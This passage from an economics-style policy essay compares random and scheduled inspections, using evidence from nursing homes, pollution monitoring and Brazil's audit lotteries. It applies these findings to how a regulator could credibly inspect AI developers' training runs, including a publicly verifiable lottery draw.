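Choosing the wrong kind of timing wastes money. Suppose that, without inspections, shirking forever would be worth 1.6 times as much to the agent as working forever. If the project ends at a rate of 1.5% a day under honest work and 1% under shirking (both including interest), random inspections cost about a third more than scheduled ones. If the two rates are swapped, random inspections cost about a sixth less. If the rates are equal, both policies cost the same, which agrees with the 90-day run, where an unpredictable date didn't help the regulator when the evidence lasted.

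The results so far assume that an inspection always exposes past shirking. If shirking leaves evidence only some of the time, an agent that has just passed one inspection will probably pass another the next day, so the principal should space inspections out. Scheduled inspections are then also best for some maintenance work. When shirking greatly raises the risk of a breakdown, the principal should wait for a fixed period after each inspection, possibly inspect on the day that period ends, and otherwise inspect with a constant probability each day until the next inspection occurs.

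For example, suppose the project has a 1% chance of ending each day under honest work and a 2% chance under shirking, and each day of shirking has about a 5% chance of leaving evidence. With the same gain from shirking as before, the quiet period lasts about 36 days, and the chance of an inspection is then 2.2% a day. The agent can't safely shirk during the quiet period, because any evidence it leaves will still be there when inspectors return. But if going back to work quickly removes the evidence, the agent can do so just before a scheduled visit, and random timing is best again.

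### What happens when people can see an inspection coming

The timing of US nursing home inspections is partly predictable. Inspectors must visit each home without warning at least every 15 months, and about once a year on average. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) found in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* that 74% of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the last one. The chance of an inspection in a given week, if none has come yet, is close to zero for about 35 weeks and then climbs steeply. Inspections of mines, restaurants and drug factories show similar cycles. Even an agency that wants its inspections to be a surprise can fall into such a routine if it isn't required to choose dates by lottery.

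Gandhi and colleagues measured the homes' effort week by week, mainly using payroll records for 2017 to 2019. Effort stayed fairly high for about 20 weeks after an inspection, while inspectors might return to check on repairs. It then fell, and rose again as the next inspection approached. Patients' survival followed the same pattern. An increase in effort of one standard deviation (a measure of how much something varies) was associated with 5.4% lower mortality. Patients' expected survival, based on their health before admission, did not change over the cycle, so changes in the mix of patients probably do not explain the result.

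Effort also rose more when the risk of inspection went from none to small than when it went from moderate to high, so spreading the same risk evenly over the year should produce more effort in total.

They then built a model of the homes' behaviour to estimate how much more.

| Timing, with the same number of inspections | Lives saved a year, compared with no inspections |
|---|---|
| Fully predictable | 771 |
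| As now | 886 |
| Fully unpredictable | 978 |

Making inspections unpredictable would save as many extra lives as carrying out 10% more of them. An earlier version of Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025) put the figure at 12%. The regulator would lose only about 2.7% of its information about the homes, because some would go a long time between visits. This supports the trade-off that Varas and colleagues describe, and suggests that in this case the gain in effort is worth much more than the lost information.

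The cycle in effort comes from real data, but the estimated gain from unpredictability comes from a simulation. That gain is plausible partly because homes in states with shorter inspection cycles raised their effort sooner, as we would expect if they were responding to the risk of a visit.

Even a few hours' notice can reduce the number of violations an inspector finds. In Los Angeles County, hotels and food courts often contain several food businesses, and an inspector may check more than one on the same day, so the later ones can have warning. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, compared each business's results on such days with its own results on days when it was the only one inspected. Across 9,545 inspections of 1,913 businesses, inspectors found 7.75% more violations when a business was the only one inspected, and 16.3% more of the most serious kind.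 The true effect of surprise is probably larger, because the shared-day results include the first business inspected, which gets no warning either.

Longer notice seems to have a larger effect. In 2020, Maricopa County in Arizona moved routine inspections of kitchens in places such as hospitals and nursing homes to video calls scheduled in advance. Because video might hide some problems, Makofske (2024), in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, tracked five violations that inspectors check for with the same kinds of test in either format. Inspectors found 53% fewer of these by video, and the drop disappeared at the next in-person visit. At that visit, they also found 28% more violations of all kinds than before the change, which suggests that standards had slipped in the meantime.

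Each year, the US Environmental Protection Agency publishes a calendar of the days, one in every six, when many monitoring sites must measure particles in the air. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 and found that pollution near 1,193 sites in 563 counties was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. There was no such gap near sites that measured every day, and the gap near a site on the six-day schedule disappeared when the site closed.

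The average effect is small, probably because most polluters can't easily change their behavior from day to day. But the gap was over 7% in counties whose pollution had exceeded the legal standard the previous month. Local governments, which face penalties if their county fails, were also 10% more likely to issue a public air quality warning on a monitored day, for example asking people to drive less. Predictable timing therefore did the most damage where the incentive to cheat was strongest, and a regulator of training runs should expect the same of a developer close to a limit.

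Air pollution is an extreme case of fading evidence, since nobody can measure Tuesday's pollution on Wednesday. Measuring every day solves the problem, as complete records of a training run would. Daily measurement costs about twice as much per site as measuring one day in six, according to 1993 figures that Zou cites.

### Which description fits a training run?

The case for random timing is strongest for rules about security and control. A developer may have to keep intruders away from the model, or keep the model itself off the internet while it trains. These tasks need steady attention, as guarding a nuclear plant does, and neglect makes a public failure more likely. Staff can also hide the evidence of neglect quickly, by locking a door or changing a setting back within minutes of hearing that inspectors are on their way. Both theories therefore favour visits at a roughly constant hazard.

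Training a new model is also a search for a breakthrough, and the theory supports scheduled inspections of such a search only if breaking the rule delays the breakthrough. That could be true of a developer that receives public money for safety research and spends it on something else, since slow progress prolongs the funding. A funder should check such a project at fixed milestones.

Training on undeclared data is different, because it probably brings success sooner. The model of breakthroughs and breakdowns doesn't include this kind of violation, but its logic suggests random timing, since a developer that expects to finish early has little reason to fear a late inspection. But if the records outlast the run, inspectors can check them after training has finished, and this reason for random timing no longer applies.

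Enforcing a cap on compute may require even less surprise. A developer that exceeds the cap without adding chips must train for longer than it declared, so an inspector who arrives on the day the run should have ended would find the chips still running.

The regulator may also want to know what a model can do, whether or not the developer has broken a rule. It needs to know this before certain decisions, such as whether to allow the model's release, so it should schedule the review before them. The developer will know the date, but this matters less if it has little to gain from hiding what the model can do. If a poor result could block the release, the regulator should keep some of the test's content secret.

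A single run may therefore need both kinds of inspection. The regulator could read the records of randomly chosen runs on a fixed date before release, and make unannounced visits during training to check whatever the records don't show. The nursing-home estimates give a rough idea of how much surprise would help in those visits. Fully unpredictable timing saved about 27% more lives than a fixed schedule with the same number of inspections, but only 10% more than the partly predictable timing that regulators already use. If keeping inspectors ready to leave at any time took much more than a tenth of the budget, a regulator in a similar position would do better to accept some predictability and spend the money on more inspections.

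## Why might a developer doubt the regulator's promise?

Random inspections deter a developer only if it expects the regulator to carry them out. In the invented example, the developer has reason to doubt that the regulator will. Once every developer complies, inspections cost money and uncover no violations, so a regulator that considered only the current run would skip them.

Something like this happened in aviation. From the early 2000s, the US Federal Aviation Administration saved money by trusting manufacturers to certify more of their own planes, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX then killed 346 people. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) cites the case as a warning and notes that a congressional investigation largely blamed the crashes on "grossly insufficient oversight".

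A regulator can also break its promise without wanting to. Ahmadzadeh (2026) gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*. The agency's emission standards are law, but Congress votes on its enforcement budget every year, so the agency can't credibly promise to audit a fixed share of firms.

A regulator that intends to keep its promise can make up for some doubt by promising more inspections. If a developer sees only a 60% chance that the regulator will keep its promise, the regulator must announce a rate of 20.8% for the developer to expect 12.5%. Keeping that promise costs 0.42 per run instead of 0.25. But if the developer puts the chance below 12.5%, even a promise to inspect every run won't deter it.

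### Why nobody notices a skipped lottery

A developer might doubt a promise of random inspections because it can't easily tell when the regulator breaks it. If the regulator had promised to inspect on a fixed date, the developer would know the next day whether it had kept its word. But if the regulator promises to inspect one run in eight and doesn't inspect a given run, the developer learns very little, because an honest regulator would also skip seven runs in eight. A regulator that draws lots in private can select a run, decide not to inspect it, and leave no sign that the run was ever selected.

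The number of inspections in a year is weak evidence of whether the regulator is keeping its promise. With 40 runs a year and an announced rate of 12.5%, an honest regulator makes five inspections on average, but it makes two or fewer in about one year in nine. A regulator that secretly halves its rate makes two or fewer in just over half of years. A count of two is therefore suspicious but doesn't prove cheating, and a developer that sees only the inspections of its own runs has even less evidence.

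Since developers can't see a skipped inspection, skipping doesn't change how they behave, and the regulator saves 2 each time. Developers can work this out, so they don't believe the promise. The regulator is then back in the equilibrium without commitment, where it loses 2.5 per run.

### Appointments as a substitute for trust

Achim and Knoepfle ask what a regulator should do if it can't commit but will deal with the same firm for a long time. In their model, a firm moves in and out of compliance. Effort makes compliance more likely but can't guarantee it. The firm always knows whether it complies and reports this to the regulator, which can check only by paying for an inspection. The regulator can fine the firm, but only up to the point where the firm would rather leave the business.

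In the regulator's best equilibrium, the firm can predict when inspections will happen. While it reports that it complies, it pays nothing and the regulator inspects it at fixed intervals. If it reports a breach, the regulator doesn't inspect it, but the firm pays a fine at once and a further fine for as long as the breach lasts. The first fine is smaller if the breach comes soon after an inspection, so that the firm gains nothing by hiding the breach and hoping to fix it before the next one.

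The developer reports truthfully, so the regulator knows the result of every inspection before it starts. The regulator inspects anyway because the developer is watching whether it does. If the regulator skips an inspection that is due, the developer concludes that the regulator has stopped paying attention and stops making an effort, which leaves the regulator worse off than if it had inspected.

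A regulator in this position can't gain by randomising. It would leave the date to chance only if every date suited it equally well, since otherwise it would quietly choose the one that suited it best. But if they all do, it could fix a date in advance and be no worse off, and the developer would then notice if the inspection didn't happen.

Achim and Knoepfle prove that a regulator would spend less if it could commit to inspecting at random, with a constant chance at every moment, than it does on predictable inspections. The saving can be large, as an example with invented numbers for their formulas shows. Suppose effort costs the firm 1 a year, the most it can lose is 30, and the interest rate is 10%. Events that can change its compliance come twice a year on average, and after each one a firm that makes an effort has a 90% chance of being in compliance. Predictable inspections must then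 come every 18 months, while random ones are needed only once every 16 years on average. If such events come monthly instead, predictable inspections must come every four months, but random ones are needed slightly less often than before.

The gap widens because a firm that can change its compliance quickly can neglect its duties now and recover before the next appointment. An uncommitted regulator therefore has even more reason than a committed one to require records that last.

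A predictable schedule for training runs has to set a known inspection date for every run, such as the day training ends. If it covered only every eighth run, the developer would break the rule on the other seven. If the records last until the inspection, inspecting every run deters every violation, and the regulator loses 2 per run. That is slightly better than the 2.5 it loses in the equilibrium without commitment, but eight times what it loses under a random rule that developers believe. The schedule also isn't automatically credible. Skipping one inspection saves the regulator 2, but if developers respond by going back to violating on 2.5% of runs, it loses an extra 0.5 on each later run. It will therefore keep to the schedule only if it cares about at least the next four runs.

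This argument depends on the regulator and the firm meeting repeatedly. Achim and Knoepfle cite Reinganum and Wilde (1985) for the result that a regulator that meets a firm only once can't get it to comply without full commitment. They also cite Ben-Porath and Kahneman (2003), who proved that full compliance is possible without commitment if the parties meet repeatedly and are patient enough.

Random inspection can also happen without commitment, but usually alongside some cheating. In Khalil (1997), as Ahmadzadeh describes it, audits are random, and the other side decides whether to audit only after the regulated party takes an action that everyone can see. In *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025), a principal repeatedly decides whether to keep allocating resources to an agent, and inspects to check that the agent is still eligible.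 When trust is high, inspections are random and the agent makes only partial effort. The invented example has the same pattern when the regulator doesn't commit.

### Committing to only part of the rule

An audit rule covers whom the regulator will inspect and what it will do afterwards, and a regulator may be able to commit to one without the other. Ahmadzadeh studies this difference in a model where a regulator sets a pollution limit for a firm. Only the firm knows how cleanly it can operate. A clean firm wants to pass as a dirty one to get a laxer limit, but an inspection would reveal the truth. The regulator cannot use fines or subsidies, and the firm can shut down or move away if the limit is too strict.

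A regulator that can commit to everything gives the cleanest firms a common limit without inspecting them, inspects firms in the middle at random, and sets limits that the dirtiest firms won't accept. An honest firm in the middle group gets a laxer limit if it is inspected than if it isn't, and both limits are laxer than the regulator would like. Relaxing the limit further after an inspection is an efficient way to reward honesty, because the inspection would catch a firm that lied and keep it from benefiting.

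Once the inspection is over, though, the regulator knows how clean the firm is and would prefer to impose the stricter limit. It does so if it has committed only to its inspections. Honest firms expect this, so the reward disappears, and random inspection is no better than always inspecting some firms and never inspecting others. The regulator may also have to inspect some dirty firms that it would rather turn away, because it would otherwise be tempted to relax the limit for firms it hasn't inspected.

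If the regulator has committed only to the limits, random inspection again brings no advantage, but the regulator can credibly promise to inspect with certainty. It does this by committing to a very strict limit for any firm that is due for inspection and doesn't get one. The firm would leave rather than accept that limit, so a regulator that skipped the inspection would save its cost but lose the whole benefit of having the firm operate. Ahmadzadeh proves that committing only to the limits is at least as good for the regulator as committing only to inspections.

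The result doesn't apply directly to the invented example, where random inspection works because the law imposes a loss of 180 on a violator regardless of what the regulator wants by then. It is a useful warning if the regulator has discretion over penalties, or wants to reward a passed inspection with lighter supervision later, because it would then have to commit to those consequences as well as to the lottery. A law could also use the idea of the impossible limit by keeping a selected model off the market until inspectors have examined its run.

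### What if developers see the rule imperfectly?

The theory of leader-follower games assumes that the follower sees what the leader has committed to. Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise in what the follower sees can destroy the leader's advantage.

Suppose the regulator must choose between inspecting 25% of runs and inspecting none. Developers learn its choice from a report that is right 99% of the time. If they saw the choice perfectly, the regulator would choose 25%, developers would comply, and the regulator would lose 0.5 per run. Now suppose developers feel certain the regulator has chosen 25%. If the report shows zero, they assume the report is wrong and comply anyway. But then the regulator can choose zero and save the money it would have spent on inspections, so developers shouldn't have felt certain. The same reasoning rules out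 any equilibrium in which the regulator is sure to choose 25%, however small the report's chance of error.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out mixed strategies. If players may randomise and the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation.

In the example, the regulator chooses an inspection rate of 25% with probability 0.99 and zero with probability 0.01. A report of zero is then as likely to be wrong as right, so developers who see one expect a rate of 12.5% and are indifferent between complying and violating. They violate about 0.5% of the time after such a report, which is just enough to stop the regulator from preferring zero. The regulator loses about 0.504 per run, almost the same as with perfect observation.

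Slight noise is therefore not a good reason to give up on commitment, although the case for commitment is weaker with more players. According to *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, at least one outcome of the game without noise nearly always remains when a little noise is added, but it may not be the one the leader wants.

The cost of checking whether the regulator keeps its promise may do more damage. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that when a follower must pay a small fee to see what the leader did, the result in many standard games is the same as if the follower couldn't see it at all. A developer that is confident in the regulator won't pay lawyers to check the regulator's inspection records, and a regulator that knows nobody is checking can inspect less than it promised. The result depends on how the follower learns what the leader did.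 *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds an equilibrium that keeps the full value of commitment when the follower can choose how precise a signal to pay for. Making the inspection records free and easy to read would still be sensible.

In all of these papers, the follower gets some direct evidence of the leader's choice. A developer facing a private lottery sees only a handful of visits, which are much weaker evidence than a report that is right 99% of the time.

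### Would the regulator's warnings be honest?

A regulator that sends warnings has a second promise to keep. If it can inspect 100 of 1,000 runs, its best policy is to warn the developers of 800 runs, including the 100 it inspects. This limits its loss to 20.2 per run.

If developers believed this policy, the regulator could warn all 1,000, every developer would comply, and the regulator's loss would fall to 0.2. Sending warnings uses no resources, so a regulator that can send them at will wants to warn everyone. Developers who expect that learn nothing from a warning, so they go back to assuming a 10% chance of inspection and violate on every run.

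Counting the regulator's warnings might help keep it honest. *Credible Persuasion*, by Lin and Liu, proposes a similar test, under which a message policy is credible if the sender can't gain by changing which cases get which message while sending the same number of each.

The policy in the example fails the test. Suppose the regulator warns one developer, whose run it will inspect, and doesn't warn another, whose run it won't inspect. The first developer complies and the second violates, so the regulator loses 2 + 100 = 102. If it swaps the two messages, the second developer complies, while the first violates and inspectors probably catch it. The regulator then loses 22. By making this swap for all 100 inspections, it could cut its loss from 20.2 to 12.2 per run and still send exactly 800 warnings.

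The regulator would like to deter the developers it won't inspect and catch violations by the ones it will. No message policy in the example can pass Lin and Liu's test and still deter anyone, because whichever message makes developers comply, the regulator would rather inspect those who got the other one. To detect a breach, an outsider would have to compare the warnings with the inspections themselves. This is possible afterwards, since a single inspection of a run that got no warning would show that the regulator had broken its policy.

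In *Bayesian persuasion under partial commitment* (Min, 2021), the sender's commitment binds only with some probability, and the sender never does worse as that probability rises. In the inspection example, a commitment that might not bind can deter as many violations as one that certainly does. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the regulator is bound by its policy and a 50% chance that it is free to warn everyone. It carries out its 100 inspections either way. The regulator can make up for the doubt by promising to be more honest when it is bound, warning only five in nine of the runs it won't inspect instead of seven in nine. A warning then still means a 12.5% chance of inspection, and on average the regulator still deters violations on 80% of runs.

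This works as long as the chance that the policy binds the regulator is at least two in nine (about 22%). Below that, a warning won't persuade a developer, even if a bound regulator would issue warnings only for runs it will inspect.

But the regulator has to know how much developers doubt it. If it uses the original policy and developers think there is a 10% chance that it is warning everyone, a warning means only a 12.2% chance of inspection. That is just below the threshold, so even a small doubt eliminates all deterrence if the regulator hasn't allowed for it. This is another reason to send fewer warnings than would be optimal in theory.

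A regulator that will send warnings for years may stay honest to protect its reputation. *Persuasion for the Long Run*, by Best and Quigley, studies a sender whose only reason to be truthful today is to be believed later. This incentive depends on what developers can find out about past warnings. If 40 developers with one run each never tell each other whether they were warned, none of them can tell whether the regulator warned 32 of them, as promised, or all 40.

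### When inspectors know where to look

A regulator may also depart from a lottery for a good reason. If a whistleblower reports one developer and the lottery selects another, inspecting only the second looks foolish.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report an experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator on 960 industrial plants. They assigned about half of the plants to receive extra inspections, which the regulator had to allocate at random. According to a summary of the trial by the research network J-PAL, also titled *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, each of these plants was sure of one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year.

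The experiment more than doubled the number of inspections, but Duflo and colleagues found that it raised compliance only slightly. They think this was because the extra inspections were badly targeted. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about which plants polluted most.

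The result is a serious warning against replacing inspectors' judgement with a lottery, but it is weaker evidence about an announced audit rule, for two reasons. First, the treatment that J-PAL describes was more inspections, allocated at random. It didn't include telling plants their new chances of inspection, so the trial mainly measured the effect of the inspections themselves, not the effect of believing a promise before they happen.

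Second, a violation in Gujarat often had no consequences. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that, across the stages of a case, officials left a plant alone about 70% of the time even when its latest reading was more than five times the legal limit. If only 30% of detected violations in the invented example led to a penalty, and developers otherwise kept their gain, the deterrence threshold would rise from 12.5% to about 42%, and extra inspections that stayed below it would deter nobody.

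Shortly before the trial ended, the regulator also sent some plants letters reminding them of their duty to meet the limits. The letters had no significant effect on pollution or compliance. They contained no new information about who would be inspected, unlike the warnings in a message policy.

A regulator could combine the two approaches by giving every run the same minimum chance of inspection and adding inspections where it has grounds for suspicion. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs break the rule by accident, and a warning sign, such as unusual power use, appears in half of those and in 5% of compliant runs. About 55 runs would then look suspicious. Inspecting all of them would find four of the ten breaches, while 125 random inspections would find only one.

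The regulator would carry out the targeted inspections even without a commitment, because a suspicious run has a 9% chance of being in breach, well above the 2.5% at which an inspection's expected benefit covers its cost. If added to a minimum random inspection rate of 12.5%, the targeted inspections would cost about 0.1 per run and prevent average harm of about 0.35.

The regulator shouldn't make room for inspections of suspicious runs by cutting the random minimum. With a fixed budget of 125 inspections, checking the 55 suspicious runs would leave 70 for the other 945, a rate of 7.4%. A developer that knew how to avoid the warning signs would then expect to gain about 8 from a violation. If developers couldn't avoid them, the regulator wouldn't need random inspections, since a violator would have at least a 50% chance of triggering an inspection. But few regulators could be sure their warning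 signs were that reliable, especially against a company with skilled engineers and a strong reason to hide something.

The Gujarat experiment came fairly close to testing a random minimum, because it added random inspections to those the regulator already made. The benefit was small. A random minimum for training runs would have a better chance of working if developers knew about it in advance and if detected violations reliably led to penalties.

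Adding discretion also gives the regulator a new way to break its promise. If it has promised five random inspections this year, it can inspect the five most suspicious runs and report that it chose them at random. It will have done the promised number of inspections, and may even find more violations than it would with a real lottery, but a developer whose run looks clean will no longer face any risk of inspection. Developers therefore need some way to tell which inspections came from the lottery.

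## What could make the commitment believable?

Developers are more likely to trust a lottery they can check. The draw should be impossible to predict or steer, and anyone should be able to confirm afterwards which runs it selected. Unpredictable inspections saved more lives in the nursing-home simulation and also worked better in *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), a field experiment with vendors who sold hake illegally.

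### A draw that anyone can check

Suppose developers plan 40 runs for next year and the regulator has announced an inspection rate of 12.5%. A suitable draw has five steps.

1. Developers register their runs by a deadline. The regulator numbers the runs from 1 to 40 and publishes the list, so nobody can add, drop or renumber a run after learning which numbers the draw selects. If the plans are confidential, the public list can show only the numbers, and each developer can check its own.
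2. The regulator picks a secret random number, called a seed, and publishes its hash. It then can't switch to another seed later. The seed must be long, because a developer could hash all the million possible six-digit seeds and see which one matches.
3. At a time fixed in advance, a source outside the regulator's control produces a public random value. This stops the regulator from picking a seed that gives the result it wants.
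4. For each run, a fixed formula hashes the seed, the public value and the run's number together. The result is a string of symbols, each of which can take 16 equally likely values (0 to 9 and a to f). Inspectors visit the run if its string starts with 0 or 1, which has a probability of 2/16, or 12.5%. If the string for run 17 starts with 1 and the string for run 18 starts with c, they visit run 17 only. The formula leaves officials no room to favour anyone.
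5. Once the inspections are over and no developer can still break the rule on a registered run, the regulator reveals the seed. Anyone can check it against the published hash, recompute the 40 strings and compare the selected runs with the inspections that took place.

The draw needs both the seed and the public value. If it used only the public value, developers could work out which runs were selected as soon as the value appeared, and could safely commit violations on the rest. If it used only the seed, the regulator could keep trying seeds until it got a selection it liked. About 26% of seeds would spare all ten runs of a favoured developer, so the regulator would need about four tries to find one. Finding a seed that selects five particular runs and no others would take about 3.5 million tries, which a laptop could do in under a minute. The exact time of the public value must also be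 fixed in advance. If the source produced a value every minute and the regulator could choose any minute in an hour, it would have 60 draws to choose from.

If the draw is public rather than private, even one selected run that goes uninspected proves that the regulator broke its promise. The regulator also can't inspect the five most suspicious runs and pretend that the lottery chose them.

This gives the regulator a selfish reason to keep its word. Skipping all five inspections expected in a year would save it 10. But once the seed came out, developers would stop believing the regulator, and over the next 40 runs it would lose 2.5 per run instead of 0.25, or 90 more in total. So the regulator does better by keeping its promise if it gives next year's losses at least an eighth of the weight of this year's. An official who expects to leave before the seed comes out may give them less.

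Two weaknesses remain. A regulator with something to hide could claim to have lost the seed, so a court or national audit office should hold a sealed copy. Anyone who knows the seed can also work out which runs are selected once the public value appears, and could sell that information to developers. The regulator can limit the damage from a leak by using a separate seed for each run and giving inspectors each result only when they need it.

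### Beacons, dice and verifiable functions

The public value can come from a randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at fixed intervals. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs one that publishes 512 random bits every minute. Users have to trust that the institute doesn't know the numbers in advance, which a developer might doubt if the regulator belongs to the same government. In another beacon, drand, a group of universities, companies and other organisations produces each number jointly, so a few dishonest members can't predict or change it.

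Dice are easier to understand. Before Colorado audits an election, officials roll ten-sided dice at a public meeting to get a 20-digit number, and a published formula turns it into a list of ballots to check by hand. Everyone learns the selection at once, which does no harm because voters have already cast the ballots. A regulator could use dice alone for runs that have ended, if developers have already handed over hashes of their records. For runs still under way, dice could supply the public value, but the regulator would also need a secret seed.

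The regulator can replace the seed with a verifiable random function, which Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Salil Vadhan proposed in 1999, and reveal results one at a time. It publishes one key before the draw and keeps a matching key secret. For each run, it uses the secret key to turn the public value and the run's number into a random-looking result and a proof. Anyone can use the public key and the proof to check that no other result was possible.

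An inspector could then prove on arrival that the lottery had chosen run 17, without revealing anything about run 18. With a single seed for all 40 runs, the developer could not find out until the end of the year whether the regulator had singled it out. However, fewer people can follow the mathematics, and anyone who stole the secret key could work out each later draw as soon as its public value appeared.

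### Who plans, who inspects and who pays

A random draw can reveal that an inspection was skipped, but it can't make anyone carry one out. Achim and Knoepfle suggest having one body plan inspections and another carry them out, as in German banking supervision. There, the European Central Bank or the regulator BaFin schedules audits of banks, and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, carries them out. The planner has no reason to cancel an inspection because it doesn't pay for it.

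They distinguish this from two arrangements that look similar. If another body takes over all oversight, it faces the same temptation to skip inspections. Repaying the regulator for each inspection works only if the payment matches the cost. The regulator still has a reason to skip inspections if the payment is too small, and has a reason to do more than necessary if it is too large. Even when the roles are separate, the body that inspects may do the job badly to save effort.

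Achim and Knoepfle also suggest that a regulator that oversees many firms should inspect a fixed share of them and publish the results. The US Environmental Protection Agency's public database listed more than 44,000 facilities inspected in the 12 months to April 2021. At that scale, the number of inspections is good evidence of whether a regulator is keeping to its announced rate. With 4,000 runs a year and a rate of 12.5%, an honest regulator would almost always inspect between 440 and 560, so a count of 250 would reveal a broken commitment. With only 40 runs, the count is weak evidence, so a regulator of the largest training runs has a greater need for a random draw that outsiders can check run by run.

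The regulator must also be able to pay to inspect every run the lottery selects. With 40 runs, a budget for five inspections would be too small in 38% of years, but a budget for ten would be enough in over 99%. A legislature could put enough money for ten inspections in a fund reserved for runs the lottery selects, and let the regulator carry over whatever it doesn't spend.

### Auditors with their own rewards

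A government could also delegate inspections to someone who gains by inspecting. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, study a government that can make binding promises only about the totals of its tax audits, because the public can't see how it divides the audit budget. If the government runs the audits itself, promising those totals is not as good as full commitment. But if it puts a manager in charge and ties the manager's pay to the same totals, it can do as well as with full commitment.

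In the invented example, an auditor that spends 2 on an inspection and earns a fee of 2.5 will want to inspect even when it expects to find nothing. Paying it only for runs that the public draw selects would stop it from inspecting too many. The fee should not depend on finding violations, for the reason Bova and colleagues give.

The government could still undo the arrangement in secret. Skipping an inspection saves the government 2.5 and costs the auditor only its profit of 0.5, so both would gain if the government paid the auditor 1 not to inspect. The contract and the payments therefore need to be public.

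In *Mediated audits*, Pollrich (2017) considers a buyer that cannot commit to auditing at all. The supplier knows its own costs, and the buyer can check them only by an audit. If the supplier revealed its costs directly to the buyer, the buyer would have little reason to pay for an audit, and the supplier could then lie safely. Pollrich solves this with a mediator who hears the supplier's report and randomly selects a contract. The buyer sees the contract but not the report, so it remains uncertain enough about the costs to find an audit worthwhile.

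The same idea can work for training runs, at least with invented numbers. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs break the rule by accident, and developers tell a mediator whether their runs comply. The mediator gives the regulator a list of 360 runs, made up of the 10 whose developers admitted a breach and 350 chosen at random from the rest. About 2.8% of the listed runs are in breach, just above the 2.5% at which inspections are worth their cost, so the regulator will choose to inspect them all. A developer that breaks the rule but claims to comply has a 35% chance of having its run listed and expects to lose about 36. If developers lose only 30 by admitting a breach, they will admit their accidents, and nobody will gain by breaking the rule on purpose.

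This takes 360 inspections, though, compared with about 125 for a regulator that developers believe. It also requires everyone to trust the mediator. Pollrich suggests that negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency and the firms it regulates work out rules together, could serve as the mediator.

Any inspector might take a bribe. In the example, a violator would pay up to 200 to hide a violation, since it gains 20 if it goes undetected and loses 180 if it is caught. *Insight into China's Economically Motivated Adulteration Risk in Online Raw Agricultural Product* (2023) models a similar problem in online food sales, where the platform covers up any adulteration that its own inspectors find. Government inspectors discover the cover-up only if they happen to check the same seller and detect the same offence. The paper concludes that relying on the platform's inspectors alone is risky.

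The second check works much better if the regulator chooses runs the auditor has already inspected. Suppose an auditor inspects 125 of 1,000 runs, and the regulator can recheck 50. If the regulator draws the 50 from all 1,000 runs, it has a 4% chance of exposing any given cover-up. If it draws them from the auditor's 125, the chance is 32%. The auditor's loss on exposure would have to exceed 4,800 to outweigh a bribe of 200 in the first case, but only 425 in the second.

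China also randomly checks its inspectors. A Xinhua news agency report, *涉120家机构 八部门开展检验检测机构监督抽查* (Zhao, 2026), describes a plan by eight government departments to check 120 testing and inspection bodies between July and October 2026.

### Brazil's public lotteries

Since 2003, Brazil's federal audit agency, the CGU, has used public lotteries to choose which municipalities to audit. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) reports 2,241 audits of 1,949 municipalities in 40 lotteries up to February 2015. The CGU uses the same machinery as a popular national lottery, and television stations broadcast the results. Announcing the selected municipalities right away does little harm because auditors examine spending from the previous three or four years.

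The programme also makes bribery difficult. The CGU recruits auditors by competitive examination, pays them well and sends them in teams of 10 to 15 for a week or two. Its head office randomly selects the projects to examine, and the auditors can't switch projects on their own authority.

Although the draws are public, mayors can't easily work out their risk of an audit, because the CGU has held as many as seven lotteries in some years and only one in others, depending on the federal budget. The average chance is 1.3% in a single lottery. Over a mayor's term it has ranged from 8.6% in the state of Minas Gerais to 26.4% in Rio de Janeiro. Mayors do know that their risk is zero for a while after an audit, because the CGU exempts the municipality from the next few lotteries.

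Avis and colleagues compared municipalities that had been audited before with municipalities being audited for the first time. Corruption was about 8% lower in the previously audited group, and legal action against corruption was 20% more likely. Using a model, they attribute 72% of the reduction in corruption to fear of legal costs. The comparison measures the effect of a past audit, so it doesn't directly test whether announcing an inspection rate deters anyone.

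An experiment in 2009 came much closer to such a test. The CGU chose 120 municipalities at random and wrote to their mayors that it would audit 30 of the 120 a year later. This raised their annual risk of an audit from about 5% to 25%. *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) found that the share of purchasing processes with signs of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points, and the share of audited money involved in corrupt purchasing fell by about 10 points. Some of the corruption may have moved to money that federal auditors don't check, or to a later year.

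The announcement had no measurable effect on health services. Zamboni and Litschig think this is because health workers who neglect their duties risk at most their jobs, and auditors can rarely prove what happened. They contrast this with purchasing, where officials must document every step and risk fines and prison for corruption. The announcement also did not affect a cash benefit programme, where most people already followed the rules. A rule about training data or compute is more like purchasing than health care if developers must keep records and violations carry heavy penalties.

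Even in purchasing, the response was much weaker than in the invented example, where crossing the threshold ends all violations. Avis and colleagues cite an earlier estimate from the experiment that the share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20% after a fivefold increase in audit risk. Ferrali and Kim are more pessimistic about the effect of past audits on municipal bureaucrats. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, they found short-run improvement only in management practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities.

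### China's random inspections

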